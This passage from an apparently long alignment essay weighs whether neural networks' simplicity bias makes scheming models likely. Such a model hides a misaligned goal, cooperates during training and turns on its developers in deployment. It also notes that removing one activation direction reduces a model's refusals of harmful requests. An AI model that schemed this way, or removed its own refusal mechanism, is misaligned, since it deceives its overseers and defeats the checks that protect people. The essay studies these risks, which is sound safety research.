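The 2018 experiments left open whether the preference for simple functions is why trained networks perform well on new inputs. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the preference by changing the networks' activation function, the fixed operation that each unit applies to its input. With the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, the preference hardly depends on how widely the random weights are spread. With tanh, a wider spread makes the network "chaotic" and weakens the preference.

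Mingard and colleagues used networks of ten layers with 40 units each, again with seven yes-or-no inputs. They varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 and sampled a hundred million networks. They then trained networks from a thousand random starting points on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly. A learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test half.

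When the target function was simple, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 did much better than those with a standard deviation of 8. When it was very complex, both did badly. The networks with the smaller standard deviation typically learned a function simpler than the target, and the others typically learned one more complex than the target. On two standard image datasets, a wider spread of initial weights also led to more errors.

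The networks with widely spread weights were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity, so the probability of each function has to halve with every bit to offset that growth. At a standard deviation of 1, it roughly did, and random networks were about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At 8, the probability fell more slowly, and random networks mostly computed complex functions because there are so many more of them.

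If goals behaved like this, a weaker preference for simplicity could make schemers *more* likely. Hubinger's example has one aligned goal of 20 bits and 1,024 schemers' goals of 25 bits each. If each extra bit halves the probability, the schemers together are 32 times as likely as the aligned model. If it takes two extra bits to halve it, the schemers together are about 180 times as likely, because the extra length lowers the probability of each schemer's goal by less. So besides knowing that training favours simple goals, we have to know how steeply the probability falls with length and whether we are comparing the simplest goals or whole classes.

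These experiments are relevant to training only if trained networks resemble random networks that happen to fit the data. Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the two roughly matched, and they find the same in their own small system. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that if simple functions take up enough of the parameter space, we could learn a simple target in a few tries by guessing parameters until they fit the data.

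There are reasons for caution, however. Mingard and colleagues recorded each function at the moment training error first reached zero, and Das and colleagues found that the scale of the starting weights can stop mattering when training is well tuned. Mingard and colleagues themselves expect that much of large models' recent progress comes from biases that the optimiser adds. They were trying to explain why networks generalise at all, a coarser question than which of two well-performing models training will produce.

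### Different architectures prefer different levels of complexity

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that neural networks have an inherent simplicity bias. They gave many kinds of network random weights and measured the resulting functions' Lempel-Ziv complexity, their frequency (how rapidly the output oscillates as the input varies), and the order of the polynomials needed to approximate them. The three measures correlated closely.

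Networks with ReLU units almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which let values bypass a layer, reduced complexity, while multiplying internal values together, as the attention layers of language models do, increased it. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, but its random functions looked like white noise and it was practically useless.

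The researchers repeated the test on an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, by generating a thousand sequences of 100 tokens from random weights. The sequences were relatively simple, but became more complex when they replaced the standard activation function with tanh or sine. A language model's bias toward simplicity therefore depends on the balance between components that strengthen it and components that weaken it.

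One of their experiments resembles the choice between colour and shape. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits next to a band of colour, with labels that a network could predict from either the digit or the colour. Just before each activation function, they multiplied the values by a constant. With a small constant, the untrained networks computed simple functions, and the trained ones relied on colour. With a medium constant, the trained networks learned the digit better. The images and labels stayed the same, so each rule's complexity was constant under any fixed measure. Changing the constant changed the level of complexity the networks were biased towards. Hubinger's remark that networks always learn colour therefore can't be true of every architecture.

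Another of their experiments separates program length from the measures that stand in for it. The inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on whether their sum modulo M fell in the lower or upper half of the possible remainders. (A sum modulo 10 is its last digit.) The researchers tested M equal to 10, 7 and 4. A smaller M makes the label flip more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks could reach perfect training accuracy when M was 7 or 4, but they generalised only when M was 10.

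In Python, these three rules are the same line of code with different numbers, and the version with 10 is one character longer than the others. Program length therefore can't explain why the networks learned that version and failed on the others, but frequency can. The networks that failed had found some other function that fitted the training data, even though a very short program would also have fitted it.

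### Small weights and short programs

Networks do sometimes find the short program for modular arithmetic, as in the grokking experiments that Hubinger cites, where the effect depended on weight decay. A recent theorem gives a reason why penalising large weights might favour short programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped networks, which apply the same layers over and over and can therefore carry out any computation. Each weight can take only a limited number of values, the smallest of which, apart from zero, has size δ. Let N(f) be the smallest total weight with which such a network can compute f, adding up the sizes of all the weights. Then, as K(f) grows without limit,

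N(f) / δ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

The proof goes in both directions. We turn a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights and their positions. Each position takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the number of weights. We turn a program into a network by storing its bits in the pattern of which weights are zero, and adding a circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program. The circuit grows with the program, but more slowly than the pattern, so its share of the total weight shrinks towards zero. For example, a program of a million bits would need roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

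This is the closest link so far between program length and something developers penalise. However, it concerns the best network that exists, and Musat says it doesn't cover how training moves through the space of networks. He also studied looped networks whose weights are drawn independently at random, as the networks grow without limit. Depending on the distribution, either networks with small weights almost never come up, or nearly all the networks run forever without producing any output. So we can't simply extend the random-network results for small classifiers to networks that can run any program.

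### Smooth functions and sudden betrayals

Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a low-frequency bias counts against schemers, which must react sharply to subtle cues. Measuring complexity by program length can give a different result, because a line of code that tests for one condition adds few bits, even if it reverses everything the program does. The same evidence from random networks supports both measures, since they correlate on the functions that usually come up, but they may differ on schemers.

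The argument requires the simplicity bias to exist in the models we care about. The bias is strong in simple ReLU networks. For GPT-2, Teney and colleagues measured how well the output compresses, which isn't the same as how smoothly the output depends on the input.

A cue that is subtle in the text may also not be subtle inside the network. Adding "not" to a question changes the text very little, yet a competent language model has to reverse its answer, so training must have taught it to turn some small differences in text into large internal ones. A schemer has to understand its own situation well, so it may represent the difference between training and deployment as strongly as it represents "not". Its later layers could then respond smoothly to that representation and still produce a sudden change in behaviour.

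Belrose and Pope could reply that the training data require a model to respond to "not" but don't require it to turn against its developers. This is a good reply, because inductive bias has the most influence where the training data don't determine what a model does. In the modular arithmetic experiment, a preference for low frequencies decided how networks behaved on new inputs even after they had fit their training data perfectly. But a preference for smooth functions mainly constrains a model on inputs near its training data. If deployment looks very different from training, even a smooth function can change a lot between them.

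Carlsmith's reply about memorising, that a schemer's goal never changes, applies here too. If a general planner produces the switch, a schemer's responses may be about as smooth as an aligned model's. The low-frequency bias therefore seems to be real evidence against schemers that must learn a separate reaction to faint signs, but much weaker evidence against schemers that work out when to act. Neither side measures how much higher the frequency of a schemer's function would be.

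### Program length and the four conditions

Program length does best on the third condition, which requires that we can define the measure independently of what training selects. Lempel-Ziv complexity fully meets this condition, and Kolmogorov complexity meets it once we choose a programming language.

The second condition, that training favours low values, holds only partly. Many common networks favour functions that compress well, but how strongly they do so depends on the architecture. The modular arithmetic experiment also shows that training can fail to find a function even when a short program computes it. Musat's theorem makes the condition more plausible for networks with weight decay, if training gets near the best solution.

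The experiments don't help with the first condition, measuring the right object, because they measure a network's whole input-output function, and a function of seven yes-or-no inputs has no world model or goal to separate. In theory, we could subtract the program length of an aligned model from that of a schemer to cancel everything they share, but we only have stand-ins for program length. These are far too coarse to reveal a difference of a few dozen bits between models that take billions of bits to describe. Musat mentions a proposal to count only what a program adds to the information already available, which comes closer to measuring the length of a goal given a world model.

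We can't say whether the differences are large enough to matter, which is the fourth condition. The choice of language can shift them by more than the advantage that Hubinger finds alarming. The link to small weights is no more precise, because Musat's theorem guarantees only that a ratio approaches 1. If two programs are each a million bits long, an error of one per cent would be 10,000 bits, which is enough to hide any plausible difference between a schemer's goal and an aligned one.

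## Complexity as the number of parameters used

Measuring program length requires choosing a programming language. Carlsmith avoids this choice by counting parameters instead. What he calls *parameter simplicity* depends on how many of a network's parameters are used to encode an algorithm. Training actually has to allocate these parameters, because a network has a limited number of them. Carlsmith admits that this notion is hazier than program length, and he leaves open how to measure it.

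### What a spare parameter is worth

Carlsmith's main reason for thinking that training favours algorithms that use fewer parameters is that they leave more parameters for other tasks. This reason depends on parameters being scarce. Suppose a network has a million parameters and its task needs only ten thousand. An algorithm that uses a hundred fewer doesn't help with other tasks, because 990,000 parameters were already free for them. Training might still favour that algorithm, but for a different reason, such as more settings of the unused parameters being compatible with it.

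Many small image classifiers are in this position. Wilson notes that large language models often aren't, because they train on so much data. There are also limits to what a network can fit into its parameters. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of problems, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, and that m features need at least on the order of m log m parameters. A network near this limit can't add a feature without giving something up. (The features in these proofs are simple ones, such as whether two inputs are both on, so the result doesn't tell us what a concept like honesty costs.)

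Even when parameters are scarce, a small saving may be worth very little. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters would do slightly better with 1% more. Saving a million parameters would then yield a ten-thousandth of that improvement, and gradient descent would have to detect it from noisy estimates based on small batches of data. So Carlsmith's reason is plausible for large language models but may be very weak.

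Superposition also makes it hard to say how many parameters a single algorithm uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small network learned to output the absolute values of its inputs, few of which were active at once. Computing each value separately would take two units per input, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. The trained network had fewer hidden units than inputs, and several units contributed to a single output. If we count every parameter each algorithm uses, the total can exceed the number of parameters in the network, while if we count only the parameters that nothing else uses, many algorithms have almost none.

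### A million parameters for honesty

Carlsmith nevertheless gives a rough upper limit on what a concept can cost. Models like GPT-4 represent a great many complex human concepts with something like a trillion parameters. He assumes that at most 1% of these represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. The cost per concept is then at most

(0.01 × 10^12) / 10^4 = 10^6 parameters.

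If the simplest schemer's goal takes only one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal saves at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this estimate quite conservative and points out that a large dictionary has about 500,000 words.

The calculation limits only the average number of parameters per concept. One concept could use fifty times the average if others used fewer. The 1% is also an assumption. If the share were 10%, the limit would be ten million parameters. Even that would be a tiny part of the model, so it seems safe to conclude that honesty takes up little of a large network.

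However, even a tiny part of the network can hold many bits. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) cites an estimate that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a million parameters hold 3.6 million bits, which is 360 times the advantage for schemers that Hubinger finds alarming. Under a strict simplicity prior, a saving of this size would decisively favor schemers. Carlsmith's estimate is reassuring only if training responds to the *share* of the network that a simpler goal frees, as his argument about spare parameters suggests it does.

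The estimate also counts the parameters needed to represent honesty from scratch, although a schemer needs the concept in its world model anyway. Carlsmith makes this point himself, and thinks that pointing to a concept the model already has may take no more than about fifty extra parameters.

### Small networks, used parameters and precise weights

"The number of parameters an algorithm needs" can mean the size of the smallest network that performs the task, the number of parameters a larger network uses for it, or the amount of information those parameters contain. Some experiments on shortcut learning report parameter counts for cues such as colour and shape, so we need to distinguish these meanings.

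Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a contest to build the smallest transformer, the type of network behind language models, that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. When he set this task for two AI coding agents, Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Other entrants have since used far fewer parameters. The contest has separate categories for trained networks and networks with weights set by hand, because an architecture may be able to represent addition even if training would never find the solution.

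One handmade entry, *TinyAdder*, has 36 parameters. Under its counting rules, a value that the network copies to many places counts once, and passing a number along unchanged adds nothing to the count. Other rules would give the same network a different size, so a parameter count depends on a choice of conventions, much as program length depends on a choice of language, though the choice probably matters less for parameters.

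The contest doesn't show how many parameters a large language model uses when it adds, because the model has room for a clumsy method or for several methods at once. Researchers working on *parameter decomposition* try to measure this use directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a method for dividing a network's parameters into simple components, so that only a few are needed to reproduce what the network does on any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) develops the approach for language models. The result depends on which inputs the researchers use. If some component mattered only when a schemer stopped cooperating, a decomposition based on training inputs could miss it.

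Both of these counts treat every parameter alike, although one parameter can contain much more information than another. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, point out that a network could in principle store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight. This network would be very simple by parameter count, so we have to count bits to rule out such cases.

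### How many bits the weights need

The usual way to do this is the *two-part code*, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain with a sender and a receiver. Both have the same inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender first transmits the weights of a network, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the labels from the network's predictions. If θ stands for the weights, the total length is

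L(θ) − log₂ Q_θ(labels | inputs),

where L(θ) is the length of the weights in bits and Q_θ is the probability that the network gives to the correct labels. The *minimum description length* principle says to choose the weights that make this total smallest, which is the trade-off that Marty and colleagues apply to features. Between a schemer and an aligned model that predict equally well, only L(θ) can decide. L(θ) depends on how precisely we write down each weight. Rounding the weights shortens the first part of the message but may lengthen the second by making the predictions worse.

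Abudy and colleagues tested whether training favours weights with short descriptions. They used small networks that solve simple language tasks exactly, such as predicting the next symbol in a string of balanced parentheses. They wrote each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 has a short description and 1117/50,000 a long one. The exact network for parentheses took 113 bits, and the researchers included it in an evolutionary search over networks. When the search penalised description length, it kept a network of 113 bits. When it penalised the squares of the weights, a standard method, it ended with a network of 1,140 bits whose error on new strings was 10.7% above the best possible value.

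They then started gradient descent from exact solutions to three of the tasks. They couldn't penalise description length, because it doesn't change smoothly with the weights. With either of two standard penalties, or with none, the networks moved away from the exact solutions during training and did worse on new strings. So in these small networks, gradient descent didn't favour weights with short descriptions, even when it started from them. This is consistent with Musat's theorem, which links small weights to short programs, because the theorem assumes that each weight can take only a limited number of values. The weights in this experiment could be small and still have many digits.

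### The learning coefficient

Instead of writing weights as fractions, we can ask how precisely we need to specify them for the network to keep working. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes this exact. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near a trained network whose loss (its average error) is within ε of the trained network's own. For small ε,

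V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c and m are constants that matter less than λ. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a measure of effective local complexity. A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost equally well.

In a network with two parameters, if the loss rises with the square of each parameter's error, the acceptable settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the second parameter has no effect, only the first has to be accurate, to within about √ε, so λ is 1/2. In general, each parameter that the data fully determine adds 1/2 to λ, one that raises the loss only with the fourth power of its error adds 1/4, and an irrelevant one adds nothing. Finding the acceptable region takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, so reducing the tolerance ε to a quarter of its value requires one more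 bit for every fully determined parameter.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the learning coefficient, λ, to minimum description length. They prove that for n examples there is a two-part code whose length exceeds the ideal by λ log n, plus smaller terms. In a textbook statistical model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, but in a neural network it can be much lower. *Math for AI safety* (2026) concludes that simplicity in this theory means a smaller learning coefficient, not fewer parameters.

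Urdshals and colleagues also tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of values and found the smallest number that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. They did this at many points during training and compared the results with estimates of λ. Models with a higher λ needed more values. Over a large part of training, the relationship was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

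This is less impressive than it sounds. Both quantities rise during training, which could explain much of the agreement. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of *bits* per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the researchers fitted their line to the number of values itself. The estimates of λ were only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic for models of this size. They trust the estimates mainly for comparing one model with itself at different times, so we can't yet use them to compare a schemer with an aligned model.

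In theory, a difference in λ could matter enormously. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider a simple misaligned solution u and a complex aligned solution v. They ask which one an ideal Bayesian learner would favour, meaning a learner that weighs all parameter settings by their prior probability and their fit to the data. After n examples,

log [P(u) / P(v)] ≈ n · (ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) · log n,

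where ℓ is the average loss on the data. If the aligned solution fits better, more data will eventually favour it. For example, if its loss is lower by 0.001 and its λ is higher by 10, the learner switches to it after about 117,000 examples.

If a schemer performs as well as an aligned model in training, the first term is zero, and more data only adds to the advantage of the simpler solution. If the aligned model has one more fully determined parameter, its λ is higher by 1/2, and the schemer is √n times as likely, or a million times as likely after a trillion examples. A single parameter would therefore be decisive for this learner, whereas even a million parameters hardly matter in Carlsmith's argument about spare capacity.

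Real training probably lies somewhere between these extremes, but we don't know where. *Math for AI safety* points out that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained on regression problems first approached a general solution with a low λ, then settled on a memorising solution with a higher one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning and predicts a similar progression from simple policies that do badly to complex ones that do well. In both cases, training eventually favours the more complex solution because it performs better, but the simplicity argument needs evidence about solutions that perform equally well. For such solutions, *Patterning* (2026) predicts that the learning coefficient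 determines which one a Bayesian learner favours.

### Are few parameters simple or fast?

Hubinger also discusses models with few parameters in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, but he treats them as *fast* rather than simple. He asks what would happen if we chose the model that fits the data with the least computation, and takes this to be the one with the fewest parameters. This makes sense for a standard network, which uses each parameter about once per pass and so needs less computation if it is smaller, but less sense for systems that reuse the same parameters over many steps.

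The label matters because schemers, as Hubinger describes them, are simple but slow. A preference for few parameters would count against schemers on his reading, but slightly in their favour on Carlsmith's.

Hubinger cites *double descent* as evidence that models chosen for speed generalise badly. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new data may fall, then rise, then fall again. In Hubinger's graph of language models trained to translate, this error is worst at the size where the models first fit their training data almost perfectly. So picking the smallest model that fits would give us the one that generalises worst. Hubinger's explanation is that real-world data follow a simplicity prior rather than a speed prior.

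This is good evidence against choosing the smallest network. But Carlsmith is concerned with how many parameters an algorithm uses inside a network of a given size, and double descent suggests that training favors algorithms that use fewer. Wilson explains double descent with *effective dimensionality*, roughly the number of directions in parameter space in which a change would noticeably increase the loss. As researchers widened an image classifier, this number rose until the network could fit the training data, then fell along with the error on new data. In a larger network, solutions that leave many parameters undetermined take up more of the parameter space, so training finds them more easily. Wilson adds that after training and compression, larger models can take up less memory than smaller ones, so a network with more parameters can end up using fewer of them.

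Hubinger predicts that double descent would disappear if we could add models in order of simplicity instead of size, because the first model to fit the data would then also be the best. He may well be right, but we could make the same prediction for effective dimensionality, so confirming his prediction wouldn't show that program length is the kind of simplicity that training favours.

The phenomenon may also matter less for the models we care about. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that it should disappear with suitable regularisation, such as stopping training early, and that it generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models. The paper makes a similar point about grokking, which Hubinger also relies on and which researchers have seen mostly on small algorithmic datasets.

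Hubinger is right that the smallest network is a poor guide to what training finds, but a large network can still use few of its parameters, as Carlsmith rightly points out. They may not disagree much about what training favours. Carlsmith observes that Hubinger doesn't always distinguish the length of a program from the number of parameters it uses, and Hubinger's talk describes simplicity in terms of how hard it is to specify an algorithm in the weights. Taken literally, this is the number of bits the weights need.

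### Parameter cost and the goal

The versions of parameter cost do differently on the four conditions.

| | Right object | Favoured by training | Defined independently | Large enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest network | No, it prices a whole task from scratch | No, larger networks often generalise better | Yes, once we fix the counting rules | Unknown |
| Parameters used | Partly, but algorithms share parameters | Plausible where parameters are scarce | Yes, though methods are new | Probably a tiny share of a large model |
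| Bits in the weights | Only for the network as a whole | Yes for an ideal Bayesian learner, unclear for gradient descent | Yes, once we fix a code or a tolerance | Possibly decisive |

The first condition is the hardest to meet, because a goal is only a small addition to a network that already has a world model. Some research does measure such additions. Urdshals and colleagues cite a study of RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, in which researchers adapted the trained model to a new task by searching only a 200-dimensional slice of its parameter space. The adapted model reached about 90% of the performance they got by adjusting every parameter. The 200 numbers don't include the parameters needed to understand language, which the model had already learned to do. The new task was not a long-term goal, but the experiment shows that the complexity added by a new use of existing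 knowledge can be measured separately and can be very small.

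## Complexity as the cost of turning a known concept into a goal

RoBERTa could learn a new task with only 200 trainable parameters because it had already learned language. Similarly, a schemer and an aligned model both already have concepts of honesty, reward and what their developers want, so the simplicity argument has to be about the extra complexity of turning one of these concepts into a goal.

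The *conditional complexity* of a goal G given a world model W is the length of the shortest program that prints G when it can read W for free:

K(G | W) = min { length of p : p prints G when it has W as an input }.

In a library of a million numbered books, an encyclopaedia might take a billion bits to write out in full and a pamphlet a hundred thousand. But someone who already has the library can pick out either one with a 20-bit number, because 2^20 is just over a million. The encyclopaedia is therefore ten thousand times as complex as the pamphlet when each is written out in full, but about equally complex given the library.

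The *pointer cost* of a concept the network already has is the extra description needed to make it the network's goal. In the library analogy, this is the shelf number plus an instruction like "pursue what this book describes". The instruction is the same for every book, so it cancels when we compare two goals. This assumes the library has the book. If it held only a dictionary and a grammar, we would have to write the book ourselves.

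### Pointers and their ground truth

Hubinger introduces pointers in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* by describing how training might proceed. Early on, a model relies on *proxies*, rough stand-ins for the objective, such as an error-prone gold-coin detector. Later, its world model represents gold coins more accurately than the detector does, so gradient descent can improve performance by replacing the detector with a pointer to that representation. When asked whether this could happen gradually, Hubinger described a new circuit that reads from the world model and influences the choice of actions. The circuit gains influence because it outperforms the old proxies, which eventually disappear.

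He thinks the hard part is specifying the pointer's *ground truth*, the thing in the world that determines what the model should do. This could be whatever a certain computer stores, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. As with the duckling's rule, the wrong choice lowers performance once training includes an example where the options differ.

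An audience member suggested the reward signal as an easy target. Hubinger replied that this could mean the value of a mathematical function or the state of some transistors, and that it is usually complex to specify in terms of the model's environment. He expects the simplest ground truth to involve things, such as humans, that are "directly in the model's ontology", meaning the set of concepts it uses to represent the world. So the length of a pointer depends on the network's concepts, which may differ from ours.

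Hubinger and his co-authors say in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that the relevant notion of complexity is roughly "description complexity given a good world model". For simplicity to favour a schemer over a model that finds out what its developers want and does it, a pointer to the true goal must take many more bits to specify than a very simple long-term goal. They think "satisfy human preferences" could take that many bits, because the model has to specify where human preferences are in its world model.

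They also describe a goal as a "camera", meaning whatever the model tracks in the world to judge how well it is doing. A paperclip maximiser needs a camera that counts paperclips. A model that predicts web text might have one that shows "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". That description leaves some cases open, such as what the camera would show if no humans were left to collect the data. An aligned predictor has to store the information to settle these cases. A schemer can settle them as it goes along, by working out which answer would gain it the most power. But it also needs a camera for its own goal, one that works in every situation the schemer might bring about. Hubinger and his co-authors therefore expect the result to depend mainly on which camera is simpler, and they suggest that developers collect their data as straightforwardly as possible.

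This changes premise 3 of the simplicity argument, which ties the added complexity of an aligned goal to the complexity of the training objective. If the world model already contains the objective, an aligned goal adds only the complexity needed to pick it out. A long, detailed objective can therefore be easier to pick out than a short one, if the short one has many near-duplicates in the world model and the long one has none.

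### Address 15 and address 125,355

Carlsmith asks why a pointer to a complex concept should be more complex than a pointer to a simple one. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi probably takes more parameters to represent. But once a network has both concepts, the goal of pursuing either one could take the form "go for that", where "that" refers to the concept.

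One possible answer, which he credits to Daniel Kokotajlo, is that the network has something like a database in which simpler concepts come first. For example, pleasure takes 23 parameters to store and is at location 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and is at location 125,355. Writing 15 takes 4 binary digits and writing 125,355 takes 17, so the pointer to wabi-sabi is only 13 bits longer, even though the concept is more than 400 times as large.

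Even this small difference depends on the database being sorted by size, and Carlsmith sees no clear reason why it should be. An efficient database would give the shortest addresses to the concepts the network uses most often. Honesty might take many parameters to represent and still have a short address, because a model that talks to people uses the concept constantly.

Carlsmith thinks the argument is stronger if we ignore the size of the concepts and consider only their addresses. Suppose the developers' goal is at location 12,634, and at least one of the first hundred concepts would motivate scheming. Specifying the developers' goal then takes 14 bits, and specifying the schemer's takes at most 7. Schemers have the advantage because training can select whichever suitable concept has the shortest address, whereas an aligned model needs a particular one. But this version no longer rests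 on the intuition that made the argument attractive. We have some sense of whether honesty is a more complex concept than paperclips, but hardly any sense of which would be easier for gradient descent to turn into a goal.

### Two readings of fifty bits

To estimate how many bits a schemer's goal could save, Carlsmith supposes that the world model contains 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, any of which could become a goal. We can give each concept its own 50-bit string, so with an efficient code the average pointer takes at most 50 bits. If the simplest aligned goal has an average pointer, a schemer's goal saves at most 50 bits, even if its own pointer takes zero bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

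The assumed number of concepts is generous, at a thousand per parameter. With 500,000 concepts, the number of words in a large dictionary, a pointer takes 19 bits. But an aligned goal may combine several concepts. "Follow instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way" involves at least four, so it might take 76 bits plus a description of how they fit together. Fifty bits therefore seems a reasonable order of magnitude, though not a strict maximum.

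Carlsmith concludes that the difference in complexity is very small, because 50 spare parameters out of a trillion can add practically no reward.

But under a strict simplicity prior, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is 2^50 (about a quadrillion) times as likely. On this reading, training selects models in proportion to their prior probability, regardless of whether the freed parameters are useful or how large the rest of the network is. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to have this mechanism in mind, but declines to assume it himself.

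Carlsmith's conclusion depends on how training selects models and on his exchange rate of one parameter per bit. For the ideal Bayesian learner in singular learning theory, each fully determined parameter counts against a model by about 20 bits after a trillion examples, so a schemer that needed fifty fewer would have an advantage of about a thousand bits.

On Hubinger's scale, being ten bits "underwater" is manageable, while being 10,000 bits underwater might require a new way of training. Fifty bits is much closer to the manageable end, which is good news for developers even if the strict prior is correct. If the two models differ only in their pointers, a 10,000-bit gap looks unlikely unless the ground truth takes thousands of bits to specify.

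A fifty-bit advantage is also fragile, because performance is measured in bits too. If an ideal Bayesian learner sees a trillion examples, the schemer loses its whole advantage by predicting them worse than the aligned model by an average of one twenty-billionth of a bit per example. Working out when to cooperate could easily worsen its predictions by that much. But the aligned model could instead perform slightly worse. Hubinger argues that a model with a slightly wrong pointer keeps making mistakes even when it understands what the developers want, while a schemer always acts on its best understanding. Either effect could outweigh fifty bits, so at this scale the simplicity argument depends mostly on the assumption that both models perform *equally* well.

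### What the wiring costs

Carlsmith warns against relying on the database picture, and real networks don't have numbered lists of concepts. A concept can influence a network's behavior only through its connections to the rest of the network. We can therefore define a goal's *circuit description length* as the number of bits needed to specify the added connections that let an existing concept steer the network's actions.

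Research on how language models represent concepts gives some idea of what these connections would look like. While a model processes text, its activations at a given layer are a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond to directions in this space, according to the summary of earlier work in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). To find the direction for honesty, for example, researchers can give the model honest and dishonest prompts and subtract the average activations for the dishonest prompts from the average for the honest ones. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations, a technique called *steering*, can change its behaviour.

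Suppose that d is the direction for a concept, and v is a direction that makes later layers choose a certain action. We can connect the two by adding this matrix to the weights of a layer:

ΔW = v dᵀ, so that ΔW x = (d · x) v.

The product d · x measures how strongly the concept is present in the activations x, and the layer then pushes towards the action by that amount. If x has 4,000 numbers, d and v have 4,000 each, so the connection takes 8,000 numbers whether d represents pleasure or wabi-sabi. Recognising wabi-sabi happens entirely in the earlier layers, which belong to the world model. On this simple picture, turning any concept the model already represents into a goal adds about the same complexity.

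The connection takes far more than fifty bits to specify in absolute terms, though a description could save most of them by copying d from the weights that already write along it. Concepts can differ in how precisely the connection has to specify d. If the directions for "what the developers want" and "what the developers will approve of" lie close together, a rough copy of d would mix them up. This is a geometrical version of Hubinger's ground-truth problem. The direction for maximising paperclips may have fewer close neighbours, or confusing it with one may not matter, because almost any long-term goal would make the model a schemer.

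### Evidence from concept directions

Much of the evidence concerns refusal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a 2024 finding that removing a single direction makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests without damaging its general abilities. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) explains that developers can also build this kind of change into the weights instead of applying it each time the model runs.

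But not every concept is represented as a single direction. The same paper notes that language models represent the days of the week as a circle. *Genesis Steering* (2026) cites more recent work that found several directions for refusal, and a separate representation of harmfulness. Some pointers may therefore need several connections. The complexity a pointer adds would then depend on the shape of the concept's representation, which need not match the amount of machinery that computes the concept.

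A network can also represent something without that representation having much effect on its behaviour. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) mentions a study of the Big Five personality traits in which the directions for the traits were good for detecting them but less effective for steering the model. So two concepts that are equally easy to detect might need different amounts of wiring to become goals.

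*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing training create a pointer. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a language model, on tasks including one where it always had to choose the risky option or always the safe one, with neither option labelled as risky or safe. Models trained this way can afterwards describe themselves as risk-taking or cautious. The researchers trained a small set of extra weights in a single layer and examined what these added to the activations. On both a training example and an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, the additions almost always lay along the same line. In effect, training had produced one steering vector. For the model trained to choose the safe option, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several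 languages.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a concept of caution and circuits that used it, and that training produced a way to push the activations towards that concept. This closely matches what Hubinger means by a pointer. A steering vector they trained from scratch worked at least as well as the extra weights on most of the tasks.

On a task where the model had to learn an unfamiliar name for a mathematical function, repeated training runs produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions but had the same effect. A concept can therefore have many pointers. Training doesn't have to find a particular one, so it has to specify fewer bits, and counting the numbers in a vector overstates how much it has to get right.

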